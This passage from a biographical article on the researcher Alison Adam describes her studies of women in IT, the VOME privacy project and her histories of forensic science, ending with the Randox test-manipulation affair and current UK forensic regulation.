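Most of the women did not think discrimination had held back their own careers, though a majority saw it in the industry. In the interviews, one woman described learning from redundancy packages that men of the same rank, skills and length of service had been earning significantly more than she had. Another had worked for a software company that had only men's toilets until the mid-1990s.

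Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for women in IT generally. Women who had left the industry were also hard to reach. The survey included no men, which avoids the crude comparisons Adam disliked but leaves it unclear whether men were any happier with their hours or pay.

One of the report's inferences looks wrong. Griffiths and Moore call it disproportionate that 71% of respondents (73% in another passage) had a male line manager. But they also say that only one in five IT workers was a woman, so if managers were a cross-section of the workforce, about 80% would be men. The figure may reflect who answered the survey more than who gets promoted.

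The interviews also produced a more theoretical paper, *Being an 'it' in IT* (Adam, Griffiths and colleagues, 2006). It starts from the idea that people associate technical skill with masculinity, which puts technically skilled women in an awkward position. It describes how some women cope by distancing themselves from IT work, and others by distancing themselves from their identity as women. In an earlier Salford project in north-west England, women had insisted "I'm not in IT" and said they were in sales or management. This fits the first way of coping, but some of them may just have been describing their jobs, a possibility the researchers partly accepted.

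Griffiths, Moore and colleagues (2007) followed up with *The Disappearing Women*, a study of women who had left the industry. Adam was not a co-author.

### The VOME privacy project

Adam's last large project on computing was VOME (Visualisation and Other Methods of Expression), a three-year study of online privacy that finished in 2012. She worked on it at Salford, with partners at Royal Holloway and Cranfield. Two research councils and the government's Technology Strategy Board funded it. Descriptions of the project do not specify her individual contributions.

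The researchers wanted to understand how people decide what to disclose online. The Kantara Initiative's *VOME* describes the aim as new models of privacy that would help people make clearer choices and improve dialogue between users and the designers of online services. According to the Newton Gateway to Mathematics, the project concentrated on digitised public services and on communities that had not previously been part of the privacy debate. This focus is close to Bell and Adam's complaint that computer ethics pays too much attention to professionals.

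Much of the work took place in those communities. In *Community-centric engagement*, Coles-Kemp and Ashenden list a card trading game, participatory video and tools built into websites among the results. *Previous Projects* describes how its author helped to produce the game and also worked on a video project with young people.

The project's three user studies tested whether graphics could help people understand what happens to their information. The researchers distinguished confidence in the institution, in the technology and in the relationship with the service, and found that people worried less about privacy as they became more aware of it. Lower concern is welcome if the service deserves their trust, but a reassuring diagram could leave people worse off if it does not. The drop in concern alone does not show which of these happened.

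## Scientific evidence and the history of forensic science

Adam turned to the history of forensic science in about 2010, while she was still at Salford. Her Sheffield Hallam University profile does not explain the change, but her introduction to *Crime and the Construction of Forensic Objectivity from 1850* (Adam, 2020), a volume she edited, suggests a possible reason. Critics in Britain and the United States were questioning how scientific forensic science is, and she thought it worth finding out where its scientific credentials had come from. The subject also fitted with her 1988 thesis, which was about Victorian scientists and their public authority.

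Forensic objectivity is the status of evidence about a crime as impartial fact. Historians who use the term treat this status as something that practices and institutions had to establish. For example, before a jury will accept as fact that a fibre on a suspect's coat matches the victim's scarf, an officer has to bag the fibre without contaminating it, a laboratory has to compare it with the scarf, and a witness has to persuade the court that the comparison means something. Adam had complained that the knower in symbolic AI had no name, whereas an expert witness is named and has to answer hostile questions.

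### Facts and expert witnesses

Adam's first book on the subject, *A History of Forensic Science* (Adam, 2015), came out in November 2015, though it is dated 2016. It covers roughly 1880 to 1940 but begins much earlier, with the idea of a "fact". Adam follows the historian Barbara Shapiro in arguing that this idea comes from law, or at least from law and science together.

In English law a fact was originally an act, and often the crime itself, a sense that survives in the phrase "after the fact". Juries decided matters of fact and judges decided matters of law. Jurors who had not seen the act had to judge whether to believe the people who had. Francis Bacon, a lawyer as well as a philosopher, helped bring this way of thinking to the study of nature, where a fact became something that a reliable witness could observe and report. The early Royal Society then spent much of its effort collecting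 such reports.

By the nineteenth century scientists were testifying in court as experts on facts, and they often disagreed. In the adversarial system each side calls its own witnesses, so a jury in a poisoning trial might hear one chemist contradict another. This embarrassed a profession that claimed to offer objective knowledge. Adam says the problem was worst in the middle and later decades of the century but lasted well into the twentieth.

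Experts needed to perform well under cross-examination. Some enjoyed it, and others found it an unwelcome contrast to careful laboratory work. In the 1930s, recruiters for the new forensic science posts chose some candidates partly for their courtroom skills. Techniques also had to win acceptance, as handwriting comparison eventually did.

The legal history of the word "fact" helps to explain why a good laboratory result was not enough for the courts. They already had their own way of deciding what to believe, which depended on the witness. Adam doesn't suggest that the word's origin determines whether a particular fact is true. She jokes that when they have a train to catch, even academics who make a career of denying facts behave as if the world is full of them.

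### Hans Gross's handbook

The methods for handling a crime scene came from abroad. Hans Gross, an Austrian magistrate, published his handbook for magistrates, police officers and lawyers in German in 1893. He was a founder of criminalistics, the systematic study of the physical traces of crime. *Adam, Alison, A History of Forensic Science*, a review by the historian Neil Pemberton for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes what Adam found when she traced the handbook's translation into English.

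The first English edition of Gross's book appeared in Madras in 1905. Adam argues that the demands of policing colonial India led to the translation and then shaped it. Later editors rewrote, expanded and adapted the book until, in some respects, it went far beyond what Gross had written. She uses the successive editions to trace how policing changed in the empire and in Britain.

This is a sensible way to use a manual, because editors tend to revise the parts that readers find out of date. But a manual is better evidence of what its editors thought the police should do than of what the police did, since a constable could own the latest edition without following it.

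Adam also traces how forensic expertise spread through Egypt. The career of Sydney Smith, whom she later studied in more detail, shows that it could travel with a person as well as in a book. Smith was medico-legal expert to the Egyptian government when Sir Lee Stack, the governor general of Sudan, was assassinated in 1924. According to her article for the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, *Sir Sydney Smith and the Development of Police Forensic Laboratories*, he and his colleagues identified the gun, one of the first such identifications in legal history. Four years later he became a professor in Edinburgh.

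### The "scientific aids" movement

In the 1930s British officials began to promote "scientific aids" to detection, often without saying what the term covered. In her abstract for a 2017 seminar (*Crime, Policing and Technology in the 20th Century*, Lawrence, 2017), Adam presents this movement as the British response to criminalistics. Her university profile calls it "Continental and Colonial criminalistics in British clothing".

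The Home Office set up a network of regional forensic laboratories in England and Wales. In a 2018 summary for History & Policy, which brings historians' research to policymakers, Adam wrote that this virtually created the job of forensic scientist. It also helped settle which tasks belonged to the police officer, the detective and the scientist. For example, if a constable finds a broken window at a burglary, somebody has to decide whether he may pick up the glass, who packs it and who explains it in court.

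The link with Gross explains where the methods came from better than why the Home Office paid for laboratories when it did. In the same seminar series, Alyson Brown described a domestic pressure, the press alarm around 1930 over "motor bandits", armed criminals whose cars gave them an advantage over the police. Such headlines might have made the government want scientific policing even if nobody had translated Gross.

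### The Crippen case

The only murder Adam uses as a case study in the book is that of Cora Crippen in 1910. Her husband, Dr Hawley Harvey Crippen, left her body in the basement of their London home and sailed for Canada on the SS *Montrose* with his lover, Ethel Le Neve. Police arrested the pair when they arrived.

Adam compares three ways people made sense of the Crippen case at the time. The press and the public thought Crippen looked like a "born degenerate", an idea that owed much to the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who believed that many criminals were a distinct physical type. Newspapers also reported that Crippen had been "captured by wireless", and made a spectacle of the new method of sending photographs by telegraph. Toxicology and pathology dominated the trial.

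Pemberton concludes from this that several kinds of forensic knowledge can shape a single case. That is true, though here they mostly concerned different questions. The talk of degeneracy was about Crippen's character, and the excitement over wireless was about how the police had caught him. Only the medical evidence dealt directly with what had happened to his wife. The case is therefore better evidence of how the public came to admire forensic technology than of how a court weighs competing accounts.

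Fiction also helped to form that public view. Adam argues that detective stories and forensic science drew on shared ideas, rather than one simply influencing the other. Sherlock Holmes used surprisingly few of the new laboratory techniques, at least compared with Dr Thorndyke, Richard Austin Freeman's later detective. In her view, Holmes appealed to readers because he made detection look like a method of reasoning.

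### Reviews of the book

Pemberton strongly recommended the book. He thought it combined a readable synthesis of familiar stories with new insights, and he liked Adam's refusal to commit to one method. He was well placed to judge, since he and Ian Burney published their own history of English murder investigation the same year.

Burney was slightly less enthusiastic in the journal *Ambix*. In a passage that Adam's publisher quotes, he wrote that the book's value lay in its synthesis of varied sources, and that its main audience was interested readers who want some context for the forensic science they see in the media. The publisher also quotes José Ramón Bertomeu-Sánchez's review, *Alison Adam, A History of Forensic Science* (2016), in which he called the book an engaging narrative for academic and general readers and predicted that it would influence later popular histories. The quoted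 lines contain no criticism.

Pemberton and Burney differ mostly on how much of the book is new. The work on the English editions of Gross looks like its most original part. The chapter on facts relies heavily on Shapiro, and historians had written about Crippen many times before.

### Objectivity outside the courtroom

The 2020 volume has twelve chapters, including Adam's introduction, and covers the mid-nineteenth century to the present. Most chapters are about murder in Britain, with others on Germany, Sweden, Ireland and the United States. Adam (2020) groups them into three parts: ways of representing crime, the development of the professions, and the media and ethics.

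The first book is largely about experts and police. In the second, Adam argues that many other people help establish what counts as objective knowledge of a crime. They include photographers, newspaper reporters and the makers of scale models, which let jurors inspect a murder scene without leaving the courtroom. The second book gives much less space to quarrels between expert witnesses. One contributor, Heather Wolffram, writes about newspapers in Weimar Germany that took on the role of psychological expert in child abuse trials.

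Adam also rejects the idea of steady progress from primitive methods to objective ones. Corinna Kruse's chapter on a present-day Swedish laboratory is there partly to show that people still have to negotiate what evidence means, even with DNA and probability calculations.

Her boldest claim in the introduction is that local arrangements "do more than influence the trajectory of knowledge; they make it". This seems right about what a court learns. If a region has no laboratory, nobody tests the bloodstain and the jury never hears about it. But laboratory funding does not change whose blood it is, and an account of how evidence became accepted needs to allow that the evidence may have been wrong.

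Adam's own chapter concerns the murder of Linda Peacock, aged 15, whose body was found in a churchyard in the Scottish town of Biggar in August 1967. The evidence against Gordon Hay, a teenager from a nearby approved school, was a bite mark. Laird, in *The Biggar Murder*, recalls that Hay's conviction became a landmark in Scots law and established the authority of forensic odontology, the use of dental evidence. Gaw, in *Vignette*, calls the case a watershed for the specialty and for Warren Harvey, the dental expert in the case and one of the specialty's British founders.

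Adam's title puts the phrase "A Triumph for Forensic Odontology" in quotation marks. Many scientists now doubt that a bite mark can reliably identify anyone. Hay may well have been guilty, but the verdict shows only that the technique convinced a court, not that it works.

### Sydney Smith and the Scottish laboratories

Adam's current research focuses on Scotland, which historians of forensic science have studied much less than England. This research includes the Biggar chapter and her article on Smith, which uses letters and government files in Edinburgh.

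In 1934 Lord Trenchard, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, offered Smith the directorship of a new police laboratory, but Smith turned it down. The post paid £1,700 a year, which Adam puts at about £110,000 in today's money, though earlier historians had suggested that the salary was too modest. Adam worked from seven confidential letters that Trenchard sent to Smith's home. Smith's replies are not in the archive, so she had to infer his questions from Trenchard's answers.

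Smith apparently asked whether the University of London would be involved, but Trenchard had not yet approached it. Smith also asked about retirement and a pension, and got only vague promises. In Edinburgh he had research facilities and a post for life. The later letters do not mention salary, so Adam concludes that it was not the main obstacle. This conclusion is reasonable, but a pension is also a financial concern, so the older explanation may have been only partly wrong.

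Trenchard, who called himself "an old man in a hurry", appointed a more junior man whom Smith had suggested. The laboratory floundered in its early years.

In January 1939 Smith wrote to the Lord Advocate, Scotland's senior law officer, offering to run a national police laboratory at Edinburgh University. The Home Office network did not extend to Scotland, and his letter prompted many memos among civil servants who knew that England was better provided for. Discussion stopped when the war began, and officials did not take up his plan when they returned to the subject afterwards. The episode is a good small example of Adam's argument about institutions, because Scotland had the expert and a costed proposal but still did not get the laboratory.

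### Randox and forensic regulation

In November 2017 Adam spoke about the 1930s laboratories at a Home Office seminar, where the organisers asked for lessons for the present. She set out hers in an article in January 2018. The Home Office network had grown into the Forensic Science Service, which closed in 2012 and left much of the work to private companies. Adam wrote that quality control had been as much a bureaucratic problem as a scientific one throughout this history. Laboratories need rules about who handles a sample and who checks the result, as well as accurate instruments.

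Adam's modern example was Randox Testing Services in Manchester, where police suspected employees of manipulating test results. Chemistry World reported that the affair had potentially compromised more than 10,500 cases across 42 police forces. Many of the cases involved drug-driving, in which a driver can be guilty just because a blood sample is over the limit, so the laboratory's figure may be most of the prosecution's case. By December 2018 courts had overturned more than 40 convictions.

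One of the drivers was Luke Pearson, a scaffolder. According to The Justice Gap's *Seven-year investigation into forensic evidence tampering collapses*, he received a 12-month ban and a £480 fine in 2017 and lost his job. A court later overturned his conviction.

Adam noted that some people would blame the closure of the Forensic Science Service, but she did not commit herself to that view. She was also interested in the scientists' motives. She wrote that people no longer think of scientists as selfless seekers of truth but are still shocked by a case like this.

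No trial has answered her question. In November 2024 Greater Manchester Police dropped the case against seven suspects, citing the amount of material and a lack of money to analyse it, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024). The allegations concerned Randox and an earlier company, Trimega Laboratories. Randox says in its *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* (2024) that it reported the suspected manipulation itself in early 2017.

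The regulator has gained statutory powers since Adam wrote. In 2018 the office set standards but had no statutory power to investigate or to force a laboratory to comply. Parliament granted both powers in 2021, and a compulsory code of practice took effect in October 2023. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to July 2025, when the regulator issued five formal demands for information but had not yet ordered any laboratory to comply with the code. The office had ten people, including the regulator, and a budget of under £1 million.

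The report also describes an error that illustrates Adam's point about bureaucracy. For three months in 2024, the company Key Forensic Services used the same batch of reference material to set up its drug tests and to check them, so the check could have missed a fault in the batch. An independent review found that the mistake had not invalidated any results. The second version of the code, in force since October 2025, requires the two materials to come from different manufacturers, or at least different batches.

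Adam was also concerned about the family courts, where a drug test can affect whether a child stays with its parents. In 2018, the regulator's remit did not cover these courts. The current code applies to the investigation of crime and the criminal justice system in England and Wales, so the family courts still appear not to be covered.

The wider forensic science system is still in trouble. In February 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice*. According to Scottish Legal News, the committee found a fragile market with almost a single supplier, poor oversight of laboratory work within police forces, and a backlog of more than 20,000 digital devices. It wanted the government to create a National Institute for Forensic Science within the year to oversee good practice and preserve specialist skills. The UK government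 replied in April, and James Miller (2026) called the reply lacklustre in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*, an article for his barristers' chambers.
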